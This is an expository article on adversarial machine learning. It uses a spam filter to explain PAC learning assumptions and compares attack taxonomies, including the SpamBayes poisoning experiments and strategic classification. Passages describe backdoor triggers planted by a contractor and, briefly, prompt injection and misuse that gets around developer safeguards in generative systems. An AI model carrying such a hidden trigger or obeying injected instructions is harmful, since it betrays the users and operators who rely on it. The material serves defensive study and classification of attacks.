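# Attacks and defences on machine learning, classified with PAC learning theory and adversarial machine learning

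## PAC learning and the assumptions an attacker can break

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data and defences against them. A spam filter or malware detector learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote, which gives an attacker extra ways to attack it. They can plant bad examples before training, disguise an input afterwards, or send inputs to the finished system and draw conclusions from its answers. Security researchers classify these attacks by what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Learning theorists state exactly what an adversary may change and prove how much error must follow.

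The theory of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant founded in 1984, provides a guarantee that holds when nobody interferes. The guarantee depends on a few conditions, and most known attacks work by breaking one of them.

### A spam filter with a million possible rules

Supervised classification means learning to label things from labelled examples. A filter that labels email as spam or legitimate, for instance, might check only whether each of 20 candidate words ("lottery", "pills" and so on) occurs in a message, so every message becomes a string of 20 yes-or-no entries. A rule is a subset of the 20 words, and the filter flags a message if it contains any word in the subset. There are 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible rules, including the empty subset, which flags nothing. Logicians call such a rule a disjunction, an OR of conditions. *Fundamentals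 for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) uses the same class of rules as an introductory example, with n words instead of 20.

The theory assumes that mail arrives according to some probability distribution D, which the learner does not know. The training sample S consists of m messages from D with their correct labels. The hypothesis class H is the set of rules from which the learner may choose, here the million word lists. The risk of a rule h is the probability that it mislabels a fresh message:

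R(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ c(x)], with x drawn from D,

where c(x) is the correct label of x. More generally, risk is expected loss. The loss here is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, which puts a blocked job offer on a par with an advertisement that slips through.

The operator cannot compute the filter's risk because D is unknown, but can compute a rule's empirical risk, the share of messages in S that the rule gets wrong. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) chooses the rule in H with the fewest errors on S.

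ERM can fail badly if H is too rich. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) describes a naive spam filter that memorises every email its user has marked as spam. It makes no errors on the sample but cannot recognise new spam. This is overfitting, and the usual remedy is to fix a limited class H before looking at any data.

### The guarantee

An algorithm PAC-learns a class if the following holds for every distribution D, every correct labelling c in the class, and every ε and δ between 0 and 1. Given enough examples, the algorithm outputs a rule h such that

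Pr[R(h) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ,

where the probability is over the random draw of the sample S (and over any coin flips the algorithm makes). The target error ε is the "approximately correct" part and the failure chance δ is the "probably" part. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, explains why a learner needs both allowances. Some kinds of message are so rare that a sample of reasonable size will miss them, and now and then an unlucky draw produces a sample that looks nothing like D.

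The original definition, in Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984), was a little different. It counted a program as learned if a machine acquired it by "any means other than explicit programming". The learner received only positive examples, which for the filter means only spam. It could also compose messages and ask an oracle, perhaps a human expert, whether each was spam. The learned rule could miss a little spam but could never flag honest mail, and a single parameter bounded both the rate of misses and the chance of failure. Valiant remarked that two parameters would be more precise. Later theorists gave the learner labelled examples of both kinds, allowed errors in both directions, and used separate parameters, ε and δ. They kept his requirement that the learner succeed under any distribution, in a feasible number of steps.

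### How many messages the filter needs

Suppose that some word list labels all mail correctly and that, given a training sample S, the learner outputs any list that makes no mistakes on it. *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989) gives a short proof that this is enough for PAC learning.

Call a list bad if its risk exceeds ε. A bad list labels one random message correctly with probability less than 1 − ε. The m messages are independent, so it labels all of them correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad lists. The chance that any of them gets through the whole sample without a mistake is therefore at most |H|·e^(−εm). Requiring this to be no larger than δ and solving for m gives

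m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

For the filter, ln|H| = 20 ln 2 ≈ 13.86. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the bound is (13.86 + 4.61)/0.05 ≈ 369.4, which rounds up to 370 messages. After training on 370 correctly labelled messages, the filter has a 99% probability of mislabelling at most one message in twenty.

The bound depends on the logarithm of the size of the class, so a much larger class needs only moderately more data. Using 40 candidate words instead of 20 would multiply the number of lists by about a million but raise the requirement only to 647 messages. Increasing confidence by cutting δ from 1% to 0.01% takes only 92 more messages, whereas improving accuracy by halving ε doubles m. But if H is unrestricted and contains every possible way of labelling the 1,048,576 different messages, the bound exceeds 14 million, many times the number of messages there are to label.

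### VC dimension

Counting the rules in H does not measure its flexibility when H is infinite. A filter that gives each word a numerical weight and flags any message whose total passes a threshold has infinitely many settings, yet it is less flexible than a filter that memorises. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, d, measures the flexibility of a class as the size of the largest set of points that the class shatters. A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling them, some rule in the class produces that labelling.

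The word lists can shatter a set of 20 messages in which each message contains exactly one candidate word and no two share the same one. For any subset of these messages, the list of exactly their candidate words flags that subset and no others. The class cannot shatter 21 messages, because that would take 2^21 different rules and there are only 2^20 lists, so d = 20. The weighted filter has infinitely many settings, but its d is at most 21.

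Blumer and colleagues proved that a class is PAC-learnable, in the sense that some finite sample size works for every D, if and only if its VC dimension d is finite (they set aside some exotic classes for technical reasons). The number of examples needed grows in proportion to d, up to a logarithmic factor. Their general upper bound is loose for a small finite class. For the word lists, it gives about 25,700 messages, whereas simple counting gave 370. Their lower bound implies that no learner can guarantee ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01 for this class with fewer than 88 messages, so 370 is at most about four times the minimum.

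### When no rule is perfect, and when D is known

The calculation so far assumed the realizable case, in which some rule in H has zero risk. In practice, no list of 20 words classifies all real mail correctly. In the agnostic setting, D generates messages and labels together, with no assumption about how they relate, and the learner aims for a risk at most ε above that of the best rule in H. If the best word list is wrong on 4% of mail, an agnostic learner with ε = 0.05 may produce a rule that is wrong on 9%.

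This weaker guarantee takes more data. Lecture notes from the University of Illinois give the standard result that, for a finite class H, (1/2ε²)(ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) examples are enough to bring the empirical risk of every rule in H within ε of its true risk, with probability at least 1 − δ. For ERM to choose a rule whose true risk is within ε of the lowest in H, each estimate must be accurate to ε/2, because the chosen rule's risk may be underestimated while the best rule's is overestimated. For the filter, the bound is then about 15,300 messages, some forty times the realizable figure. False labels can have a similar effect on a realizable problem, because they may leave no word list that fits the whole sample.

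All these bounds are distribution-free, so they hold whatever D is. Theorists also study learning under one fixed distribution, where they can prove much more, sometimes for trivial reasons. If each of the 20 words appeared in each message independently with probability one half, a correct list of five or more words would flag at least 31 messages out of 32. A filter that flags everything would then have an error of at most 3.1% without any training. Real mail does not follow this distribution. As Diochnos notes, fixed-distribution results are common in research on robustness, so it matters a good deal how realistic the assumed distribution is when such a result is applied to an attack.

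### Few examples, much computation

A sample can contain enough information to identify a good rule even when finding that rule is computationally infeasible. With 20 words, a computer can test all of the roughly one million lists against 370 messages. With 200 words, the bound rises to only 2,865 messages, but there are about 10^60 lists to test.

When the data is honest, the elimination algorithm finds a list quickly. It starts with all the candidate words on the list and strikes out every word that appears in an honest message in S, since a word from the correct list never appears in honest mail. One pass over the sample leaves a list that makes no mistakes on it. But this depends on the labels being right. Dana Angluin and Philip Laird proved that, on data with errors, finding the best-fitting AND of several conditions is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently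 in general. Diochnos reproduces the proof. The result also applies to the filter's OR rules, because swapping yes and no throughout turns one problem into the other. A few false labels can therefore mislead the learner and, when the vocabulary is large, also make the search intractable.

Whether rules can be learned efficiently sometimes depends on the form the answer must take. A proper learner must return a rule from the class it is trying to learn, while an improper learner may return any rule that is quick to evaluate. Servedio gives the standard example of rules that flag a message if it meets all the conditions in at least one of three groups. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can learn these rules properly. An efficient algorithm can learn them if it may write its answer in a different logical form.

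For richer classes even this freedom does not help. Valiant pointed out that a good encryption function is easy to compute, but an attacker who sees its output on messages they choose still cannot work out a usable approximation to it, and a learner is in the same position. Learning theory therefore has two kinds of negative result. A lower bound on the number of examples holds against any opponent, however much computing power they have, while a lower bound on computation holds only as long as the underlying problem remains hard.

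### The assumptions, and who breaks them

Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) observed in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that sophisticated adversaries know when they face a learning system and often try to break its designers' assumptions. The guarantee for the 370 messages depends on five such assumptions, and it does not cover one further matter.

1. **Independent draws from D.** The proof multiplies m probabilities together, which is legitimate only if the messages are independent. An attacker who slips messages of their own into S, or who looks through the sample and decides which ones to replace, breaks this condition. Changing the training data is called poisoning. Huang and colleagues use the broader term causative attack for any attack that influences training through its data.

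2. **Honest labels.** Suppose one message containing all 20 words enters the sample with the label "honest". The elimination algorithm strikes out its entire list, and the filter never flags anything again. ERM is sturdier, since it can write off one message as an error, but enough false labels will mislead it too. Poisoning that changes only the labels is known as label flipping; in the harsher model called malicious noise, the adversary may replace the message as well.

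3. **The same D in training and in use.** Servedio compares the learner to an animal that has found out which plants are good to eat in the savannah and then finds itself in a rain forest. A spammer can bring about such a change on purpose by writing "p1lls" for "pills". The messages that reach the filter then follow an altered distribution D′, about which the training sample carries no promise. This is evasion, and it requires no access to the training data.

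4. **Average error, not worst-case error.** A risk of 5% is compatible with failure on every message of some particular kind, provided that kind makes up no more than 5% of the mail. An attacker needs only one message that gets through, and can send it a million times. Evasion exploits this gap by searching for inputs on which the filter is already wrong. Instance-targeted poisoning creates the error instead: the attacker alters the training data so that one chosen message will be misclassified, and the average may hardly move.

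5. **An honestly run training algorithm.** The theorem concerns the rule that a correct algorithm computes from S. A company that pays a contractor to train its filter receives a rule and has to take the contractor's word for where it came from. The contractor can plant a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a message contains a chosen trigger. Testing the filter on fresh mail from D is poor protection, because a trigger that almost never occurs in ordinary mail has almost no effect on the measured error.

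6. **No promise of secrecy.** The PAC definition limits how often the rule is wrong and places no limit on what the rule discloses. Anyone who can submit messages to the filter can send 20 of them, each with a single candidate word, and read off the complete word list from the answers, a simple case of model extraction. Other privacy attacks aim at the training data. Membership inference, for example, tries to establish whether a particular message was in S, and the filter that memorises old spam would give that away to anyone who resubmitted the message.

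## How security researchers classify attacks

Security researchers start from the attacker, rather than looking for gaps in a proof by listing its assumptions. They write a threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. They classify attacks so that an engineer can check every possible threat model.

### Three axes

Most current classifications derive from one that Barreno, Nelson and colleagues proposed in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006) and developed further in *The security of machine learning* (2010). Their classification places each attack on three axes.

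Influence is the stage at which the attacker can affect the system. Causative attacks manipulate the training data. In an exploratory attack, the attacker acts only after training, by sending the system inputs and perhaps observing its outputs.

Security violation describes the kind of harm an attack does. An integrity attack gets something harmful past the classifier, such as spam into an inbox. An availability attack stops the system from serving its legitimate users, usually by making it block mail that isn't spam. In 2011, Huang and colleagues added privacy violations, in which the attacker uses the system's responses to infer confidential information.

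Specificity ranges from targeted attacks, which concern one or a few messages, to indiscriminate attacks, where any message will do. Barreno and colleagues regard all three axes as spectra, especially specificity. Two options on each axis give eight classes of attack, or twelve if privacy is included as a third type of security violation.

In one example of a causative integrity attack, a spammer plans to send the line "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" to a filter that its operator regularly retrains on new mail. The spammer first sends harmless messages such as "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that checks only which words occur cannot tell the two apart, so once it has learned to accept the harmless version, it will accept the advertisement too.

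The 2010 paper's example of an exploratory availability attack is a spammer who puts the victim's address in the "From" line of a large campaign, so that bounced messages, automatic holiday replies and complaints bury the victim's real mail. This attack has little to do with learning. Barreno and colleagues found few exploratory availability attacks on the learning component itself, and suspected that anyone who wants to cause a denial of service without touching the training data has easier ways to do it.

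### A game between attacker and defender

The 2010 paper also describes an attack as a game. In the notation used so far, with L for the learning algorithm, it goes like this:

1. The defender chooses L.
2. The attacker, who knows L, chooses a procedure A_eval for producing the inputs that the finished system will face. In a causative attack they also choose a procedure A_train for tampering with the training data.
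3. The learner receives a sample S and computes a rule h = L(S). The sample comes from the honest distribution D in an exploratory attack, and from an altered distribution D′_train in a causative one.
4. A_eval uses whatever the attacker can find out about S and h to produce a second distribution, D′_eval. A test set E comes from D′_eval, and the defender pays the total of C(x, h(x), y) over all examples (x, y) in E.

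The cost function C assigns a number to each combination of input, prediction and true label. For simplicity, Barreno and colleagues mostly assume that the attacker gains whatever the defender loses.

The influence axis determines which moves the attacker has, while the other two axes determine how C assigns costs. C assigns high costs to spam that gets through in an integrity attack, and to legitimate mail that the filter blocks in an availability attack. If the attack is targeted, only a few inputs have a high cost. PAC learning's risk is a special case. If the attacker does nothing and every mistake costs 1, the average cost over E is an estimate of R(h).

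The game leaves several details of the attack open. A_eval may include queries to h, which Barreno and colleagues call probing, or the attacker may already know enough not to need them. In A_train, the attacker may completely control some fraction of the examples or only slightly bias how the defender collects them. In the 2010 version, the attacker chooses a training distribution, and the sample is then drawn from it. Huang and colleagues restated the game so that the attacker contaminates the data set itself, which also allows an attacker to look at the sample before deciding what to change.

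### Poisoning SpamBayes

Spammers at the time mostly used exploratory integrity attacks, disguising their messages or padding them with innocent words. The taxonomy led the Berkeley group to study causative availability attacks instead. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues mounted such attacks on SpamBayes, a filter with more than 700,000 downloads.

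SpamBayes splits each message into tokens, which are roughly words, and gives each token w a score based on the training mail:

P(w) = s(w) / (s(w) + h(w))

Here s(w) is the share of spam messages that contain w, and h(w) is the share of honest messages that do. If the sample has equal numbers of spam and honest messages, P(w) is the share of messages containing w that are spam. After some smoothing, the filter combines the scores of up to 150 of the most informative tokens into a message score between 0 and 1. By default, it treats a message as honest if its score is at most 0.15, as spam if it is above 0.9, and as "unsure" in between.

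Nelson and colleagues assumed that the attacker can write any message body but has little control over the headers. They also assumed that the victim correctly labels every attack message as spam. The attack therefore works with correct labels, but it violates the assumption that the sample consists of independent draws from D.

A small calculation shows why it works. In a training set of 10,000 messages, half of them spam, a word that occurs in 10 legitimate messages and 1 spam message has a score of 1/11, or about 0.09, before smoothing. If the attacker adds 101 spam messages that all contain the word, its score rises to 0.91. A more common word, found in 200 legitimate messages and 20 spam messages, also starts at 0.09 but rises only to 0.37. Huang and colleagues point out that rare words are the easiest to corrupt, but fewer future messages will contain them.

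Nelson and colleagues worked out that the best attack message contains every word that the victim's honest mail might use. Adding a word to the attack message does not change the score of any other word, and raising a word's score never lowers the score of a message, so adding words never weakens the attack. The dictionary attack and the focused attack are both versions of this attack, and differ only in how much the attacker knows. An attacker who knows only the victim's language sends a whole dictionary, while one who knows which message to block needs to send only the words of that message.

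The experiments used a public collection of 92,189 emails, based on the archive of the energy company Enron. For the dictionary attack, the researchers trained SpamBayes on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and measured its errors on legitimate mail with ten-fold cross-validation. They compared an English dictionary of 98,568 words, the 90,000 most common words in a set of Usenet discussions, and an idealised attack that included every possible token. With 101 attack messages, about 1% of the training set, the Usenet version made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The English dictionary did less damage because it lacks slang and common misspellings. The idealised attack soon made the filter mark all legitimate mail as spam.

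The figure of 1% understates the size of the attack, because the attack messages were very long. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge this, reporting that when the Usenet attack made up 2% of the messages, it contained about 6.4 times as many tokens as all the original mail combined. The attacker then controlled about 86% of the training data, measured in tokens.

For the focused attack, they picked 20 honest messages at random as targets and started from a clean inbox of 5,000. When the attacker could guess each word of the target with probability 0.3 and sent 300 messages, the filter changed its classification of 60% of the targets. With 100 messages and a probability of 0.5, it misclassified the target 32% of the time. (The paper gives the 300 messages as 16% of the original training mail, but they would be 6% of a 5,000-message inbox, so the size of this attack is a little uncertain.)

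The dictionary and focused attacks differ only on the specificity axis, but that difference mattered for defence. Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), a test that discards training messages that reduce accuracy, caught every dictionary attack message in a preliminary trial but could not distinguish focused attack messages from ordinary spam.

Poisoning can also help an attacker get past a detector. Huang and colleagues describe an attack on software that looks for denial-of-service attacks in an internet provider's traffic. During training, the attacker sends meaningless traffic along the route they intend to flood later, so that the software learns to treat large swings there as normal. When this traffic grew by 5% or 15% a week, the detector missed many more attacks within a few weeks. Weekly growth of 1% or 2% took much longer to work but was harder to notice.

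### What the attacker knows

Barreno and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the learning algorithm and often something about the training data, because security engineers usually consider it safer to overestimate an attacker than to underestimate one. In *Wild Patterns* (2018), Biggio and Roli made the attacker's knowledge a separate category, alongside the attacker's goal and capability. They divide this knowledge into four parts: the training data, the features (the measurements that the system takes from each input), the learning algorithm, and the parameters that training produced.

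An attacker with all four has perfect knowledge and can mount what Biggio and Roli call a white-box attack. Few real attackers know this much, but testing a system against such an attacker gives an estimate of the worst case. In a gray-box attack, the attacker typically knows the features and the kind of algorithm, but not the data or the parameters. They can collect similar data, train a surrogate model on it, work out an attack against the surrogate and try it on the real system. A black-box attacker has "zero knowledge" and can only send queries and look at the answers.

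Biggio and Roli add that even a "zero-knowledge" attacker knows something about the target. Someone attacking a malware detector knows its purpose, and so has a fair idea of what its training data looked like. They also need to know roughly what the detector measures. If it classifies programs by what they do when they run, inserting code that never runs will achieve nothing.

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues define white-box attacks more broadly than Biggio and Roli do. In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"; first version 2016, published 2018), they count an attack as white-box if the attacker has some information about the model or its original training data. That includes an attacker who knows a network's architecture but not its parameters. Biggio and Roli would call this a gray-box attacker, as would Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) in their report for the US National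 Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The NIST report has the same title as the 2011 paper by Huang and colleagues, *Adversarial Machine Learning*.

Researchers who agree on a definition may still apply it differently. The NIST report describes the SpamBayes attacks as white-box, with an attacker who was aware of the training data and the model. Nelson and colleagues wrote that in many cases the attacker may know nothing beyond the language of the victim's email, and their dictionary attack needs no more than that. But the attack depends on how SpamBayes computes its scores, so "black-box" would not be quite right either.

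### What the attacker can touch

"Causative" covers everyone from a stranger who sends the filter a few emails to an employee with access to the whole training archive. Papernot and colleagues separate these cases by ordering the attacker's powers over training from weakest to strongest:

- **Read.** The attacker sees some or all of the training data. They change nothing but can train a substitute model and rehearse attacks on it.
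- **Inject.** The attacker adds examples of their own, as any user might whose messages end up in the training set.
- **Modify.** The attacker alters examples that are already there.
- **Corrupt the logic.** The attacker tampers with the learning algorithm and so controls the model itself.

They rank access at inference time, when the trained model is in use, in a similar way. The weakest attacker can reach only the pipeline around the model, for instance by putting a sticker on a road sign that a car's camera will photograph. A stronger attacker can submit inputs directly and see the outputs. An even stronger attacker knows the architecture, the parameters, or both.

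These orderings of kinds of access hold only if other things are equal. One injected message containing all 20 candidate words and labelled "honest" disabled the elimination algorithm, whereas an attacker who can modify one message that somebody else chooses may achieve nothing. Reading is also hard to place on the older influence axis, because it gives the attacker access to the training data but no influence over it. Under the Berkeley definitions, a spammer who steals the training archive and uses it to write better spam is therefore still mounting an exploratory attack.

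Biggio and Roli describe an attacker's capability partly by its limits. Malware must still work after its author disguises it, and a spam message must still persuade a human reader. They express these limits as a set of permitted modifications, which the attacker searches for the best one. They also word the definition of influence slightly differently from the Berkeley group. In their version, a causative attacker can manipulate both training and test data, while an exploratory attacker can manipulate only test data.

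NIST lists six attacker capabilities: control of the training data, the model, the test data and the source code, plus query access and "label limit". Label limit is really a restriction, since it applies to attackers who can write training examples but cannot choose the labels. NIST calls poisoning under this restriction clean-label poisoning. The SpamBayes attackers worked under this restriction, though NIST discusses them under availability poisoning in general and introduces clean-label poisoning separately.

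With query access, attackers can also mount exploratory availability attacks that involve the learning component. NIST cites energy-latency attacks, in which the attacker sends inputs that take the model an unusual amount of computation to process. In 2010, Barreno and colleagues imagined a similar attack, in which spammers flood a filter with images because its image analysis is slow.

### Generative systems and supply chains

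The NIST taxonomy has five dimensions: the type of AI system, the stage of its life when the attack happens, the attacker's goals, their capabilities and access, and their knowledge. The first dimension is new. Predictive systems, such as spam filters, assign a label or a number to an input. Generative systems, such as the large language models behind chatbots, produce text or other content, and many can also read private documents or operate software. Attacks can therefore cause many kinds of failure besides wrong labels.

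For both types, NIST distinguishes violations of availability, integrity and privacy. For generative systems it adds misuse, where the attacker gets around restrictions that the developer built in to prevent harmful uses. Misuse fits poorly into the older schemes, in which the attacker and the person the system serves are different people. When a chatbot explains how to make a weapon, the attacker is the user, and the system may be working well for that user.

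The characteristic attack on generative systems is prompt injection, in which the attacker supplies text that the model treats as instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants the text in a web page or document that the system will read while working for somebody else. NIST's index numbers each type of attack and lists it under every violation it can cause. Prompt injection (NISTAML.018) appears under availability, integrity, privacy and misuse. This is reasonable, because the attacker can ask the model for almost anything, but it means that knowing the name of the attack helps an engineer very little in deciding what to protect.

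The index also has a heading for supply-chain attacks, in which the harm arrives with a model or component from an outside supplier. This heading describes how an attack arrives, while the headings next to it describe kinds of damage, so model poisoning (changing the model's parameters directly) has three numbers, one each under availability, integrity and supply chain. NIST's web page for the report also lists an error on the page where the index begins, to be corrected in a future revision.

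### Four attacks under each scheme

The table classifies four attacks by the definitions above. Backdoors came to researchers' attention in 2017, after the Berkeley papers, so the first entry for the trigger applies the Berkeley group's definitions to an attack the group had not discussed.

| Attack | Barreno and colleagues, with privacy from Huang and colleagues | Biggio and Roli | Papernot and colleagues | NIST |
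|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flooding a spam filter's training data | Causative, availability, indiscriminate | Causative, availability, indiscriminate; limited knowledge is enough | Injection during training; integrity, or availability if the filter becomes useless | Predictive; training stage; availability (data poisoning); training data control |
| Disguising one message | Exploratory, integrity, targeted | Exploratory, integrity, targeted; the message must still make sense | Inference phase; integrity; black-box or white-box | Predictive; deployment stage; integrity (evasion); test data control |
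| Planting a trigger | Causative, integrity; specificity unclear | Causative, integrity; causative attackers also control test data | Injection, modification or logic corruption; integrity | Either system type; integrity (backdoor poisoning); training and test data control, or source code control |
| Copying a model through its interface | Exploratory; no suitable violation until privacy was added | Exploratory, privacy; black-box | Inference phase; confidentiality; black-box | Predictive; deployment stage; privacy (model extraction); query access |

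The disguised message is the easiest to classify. The original scheme was built around it, and later schemes add detail without changing its category.

Attacks that use a trigger are the hardest to classify. NIST notes that these backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control over both training and test data, so they fall on both sides of the influence axis. Their specificity is unclear because the attacker can choose any message later and make it pass by adding the trigger. If a contractor plants the trigger by altering the training code, the attack fits neither of the Berkeley definitions of influence. It isn't causative, because the contractor has left the training data alone, and it isn't exploratory, because it affects training.

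Copying a model had no obvious place in the original scheme either. Barreno and colleagues knew of an algorithm for reverse-engineering a classifier through queries, and classed it as an exploratory integrity attack because its inventors wanted to find spam that the filter would accept. But someone who copies a model to sell it isn't trying to evade it. NIST puts model extraction under privacy, though it acknowledges that "confidentiality" is the more common term in traditional security. Papernot and colleagues use both terms and say the choice depends on who trusts whom. A company that distrusts its customers wants its model kept confidential, while customers who distrust the company, or one another, want privacy for their data.

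### Where the schemes disagree

Some of the disagreements are only about words, and the worst case is "targeted". The Berkeley group calls an attack targeted if it concerns a particular input. Many image recognition researchers use the word for an attack that aims at a particular wrong answer, such as making a stop sign register as a speed limit. Biggio and Roli call this second property error specificity to avoid the confusion. The distinction disappears for a spam filter, which has only one wrong answer for each message, but an attack on a system with a thousand possible labels can be targeted in one sense and not the other.

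Researchers have drawn the line between integrity and availability attacks in different places. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues defined an availability attack as one that causes so many false positives and false negatives that the system becomes unusable. Their 2010 definition was denial of service, usually through false positives, but in 2011 Huang and colleagues again included both kinds of error. The focused attack on SpamBayes blocks a single legitimate email and leaves the filter otherwise usable. Nelson and colleagues called it a targeted availability attack, which fits the 2010 definition better than the others. Under NIST's scheme, the same attack would be an integrity violation because it changes the result for a few chosen inputs, whereas availability poisoning typically degrades the model's overall performance.

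The same action by an attacker can also fall into different classes, depending on the defender's choice of algorithm. Barreno and colleagues describe attacks on Polygraph, a program that learned to recognise computer worms from examples of their traffic. The attacker put irrelevant features into the malicious traffic that Polygraph trained on. One of its learning methods treated as essential any features that all the malicious examples shared, including the irrelevant ones. Later worms without those features got through, which made this an integrity attack. Another method scored features separately, much as SpamBayes does, and began to block innocent traffic that happened to contain the irrelevant features, which made this an availability attack.

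Attacks that look identical from outside can also fall into different classes because their motives differ. NIST reports that around 2016 attackers sent millions of emails to try to poison Gmail's spam filter. This resembles the dictionary attack, but the attackers wanted to get later malicious mail delivered, so it counts as an integrity attack. A filter operator who notices a flood of strange training messages has to guess the attacker's aim to classify the attack.

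### How much power is enough

None of these schemes specifies how much of a given capability an attacker needs. "Training data control" applies equally to someone who contributes one message in a thousand and to someone who contributes half of them. "Query access" is just as broad. NIST reports that recent black-box evasion attacks typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries, but its taxonomy assigns the same capability to an attacker with 20 queries and one with 20 million. An engineer who knows that outsiders can add mail to the training set can use these schemes to identify the relevant class of attack, but not to judge whether it is a serious threat.

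Barreno and colleagues called the fraction of training data under the attacker's control an important limitation to consider, but they did not make it one of their axes. When they sorted earlier research into their eight classes, they put a PAC theorem by Michael Kearns and Ming Li into all four causative ones. The theorem concerns how much of the data an adversary can corrupt before learning becomes impossible. The result is the same whether the adversary wants to admit spam or block honest mail, and whichever messages they care about, although the taxonomy uses these distinctions to separate the four classes.

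Experiments can supply some of the missing numbers. Biggio and Roli recommend plotting a classifier's accuracy against the strength of the attack, and warn that the classifier that is most accurate without an attack may be the first to fail under one. The SpamBayes results form such a curve. But each curve describes one system under one attack, and a cleverer attacker may do more damage with the same resources. The unit used to measure the attack's strength also matters. In the dictionary attack, 2% of the messages contained 86% of the tokens, so a defender would have done better to limit the number of tokens from each sender than the number of messages.

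Security researchers reply that engineers cannot wait for theorems. According to NIST, nobody has security proofs for the widely used learning algorithms like those that cryptographers sometimes have. Barreno and colleagues describe security evaluation as a cycle of identifying the classes of attack, testing the system against each, and then strengthening it. The first step needs only a good list. People also need shared terms. Papernot and colleagues complained that the research was scattered across machine learning, security, statistics and the theory of computation, with no common lexicon. NIST counted more than 11,000 references on the subject between 2021 and July 2024. Vassilev, the NIST report's lead author, has presented its numbered index as a way for companies to build products that check compliance, which would be hard if every customer meant something different by "poisoning".

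This is a good argument, and the dictionary attack is the best evidence for it, because the Berkeley group found the attack by looking at a part of its classification that spammers had neglected. But the argument requires a more settled vocabulary than researchers have. They still use "white-box" and "targeted" in incompatible senses, and NIST's report wrongly expands RONI, the name of the Berkeley group's defence, as "Region of Non-Interest". NIST says it plans to revise the taxonomy every year. Revisions can fix the names, but working out how much corruption a learner can survive requires a definition precise enough to use in calculations.

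## Attacks described as changes to the data distribution

In the 2016 version of their survey, Papernot and colleagues tried to give the security taxonomies a mathematical basis. They described attacks as changes to the data distribution and proved two theorems about the losses such changes can cause. The version published in 2018 keeps the description but omits the theorems, whose premises exclude much of what attackers do.

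### One distribution in training, another in use

Papernot and colleagues start from agnostic PAC learning, whose guarantee requires the data in training and in use to come from the same distribution D. Poisoning changes the distribution of the training data, while later mail still comes from D. In evasion, the training data comes from D, but the filter then classifies mail from an altered distribution D′. In both cases, the learner has minimised its errors on a different distribution from the one it is used on.

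Their spam examples show both possibilities. A spammer can add pleasant words to spam after training, so that it no longer resembles the spam in the sample. Or the spammer can put the same keyword into many spam messages while the filter is still training, and leave it out afterwards.

Many defences fit this description too. An operator who expects spammers to write "p1lls" can compose such messages, label them as spam and add them to the sample, which moves the training distribution towards D′, the distribution of messages the filter will receive. Papernot and colleagues interpret adversarial training this way, since it adds disguised inputs to the training data. But a low average loss does not rule out every mistake, and an operator cannot train on every possible disguise. Papernot and colleagues argue that to make the problem manageable, the defender has to consider what the attacker would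 have to spend or give up to make each change.

### A game with a price on every change

In the game that Barreno and colleagues described, the attacker could choose any distribution. Papernot and colleagues use a game in which changes have a price:

1. The defender, who has a sample from D and knows the attacker's costs, publishes a rule h.
2. The attacker studies h and chooses a function Δ, which turns each input x into a modified input Δ(x).

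The defender's loss is the average of loss(h(Δ(x)), y) over examples (x, y) from D. The attacker wants to minimise the average of

loss_A(h(Δ(x)), y) + cost(x, Δ(x)),

where loss_A measures how unwelcome a prediction is to the attacker. The label y stays the same, because disguised spam is still spam. The pairs (Δ(x), y) follow a new distribution D′, so the defender's loss is simply the risk of h on D′, or R_D′(h) for short.

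In what economists call a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a move and the other responds to it. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) applied this model to spam filtering. Brückner and Scheffer pointed out that a fraudster wants to make money from stolen account details, which is not the same as wanting the email provider to make as many mistakes as possible. A provider that prepares for the worst case may therefore be too pessimistic.

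They tested the idea on four email collections, training each filter on 400 of the older messages and testing it on later ones in date order. Their best version did significantly better than a support vector machine, a standard classifier that takes no account of attackers, in 69 comparisons and significantly worse in 6. Against an earlier model in which both players move at once, the corresponding counts were 16 and 14, so most of the benefit seems to come from modelling an attacker at all. The later spam was not a response to these filters, so the experiment is better evidence that planning for change helps than that spammers behave as the game predicts.

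Brückner and Scheffer defined the solution of their game in terms of the training sample. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) defined it in terms of the underlying distribution, so they also had to prove how well a rule learned from a sample would do on new cases. They call the players Jury and Contestant, and Contestant need not be a criminal. In their opening example, a school notices that pupils from homes with many books do well and starts using the number of books in admissions, so parents buy large numbers of books that go unread.

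Suppose that the children who will do well are exactly those whose homes have more than 100 books. Hardt and colleagues score rejection as −1 and acceptance as +1, so parents will spend anything less than 2 to turn one into the other. If a book costs 0.04, they will buy up to 49. A school that asks for 100 books will admit many children it doesn't want. If it asks for 150, families with more than 100 books will buy the rest and families with 100 or fewer will not bother, so the school admits exactly the right children. (Many of the right families have to buy useless books, which the school's loss does not count.)

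This works because the cost is separable, which Hardt and colleagues define as having the form max{0, c₂(x′) − c₁(x)}, where c₁ scores the starting point x and c₂ the destination x′. For such costs, Jury only needs to choose a threshold for c₂, and can do so efficiently even when the true rule belongs to a class that is computationally hard to learn. The accuracy is close to the best that any published rule could achieve in the game, though it may still be poor. For general costs, finding a rule close to the best is NP-hard.

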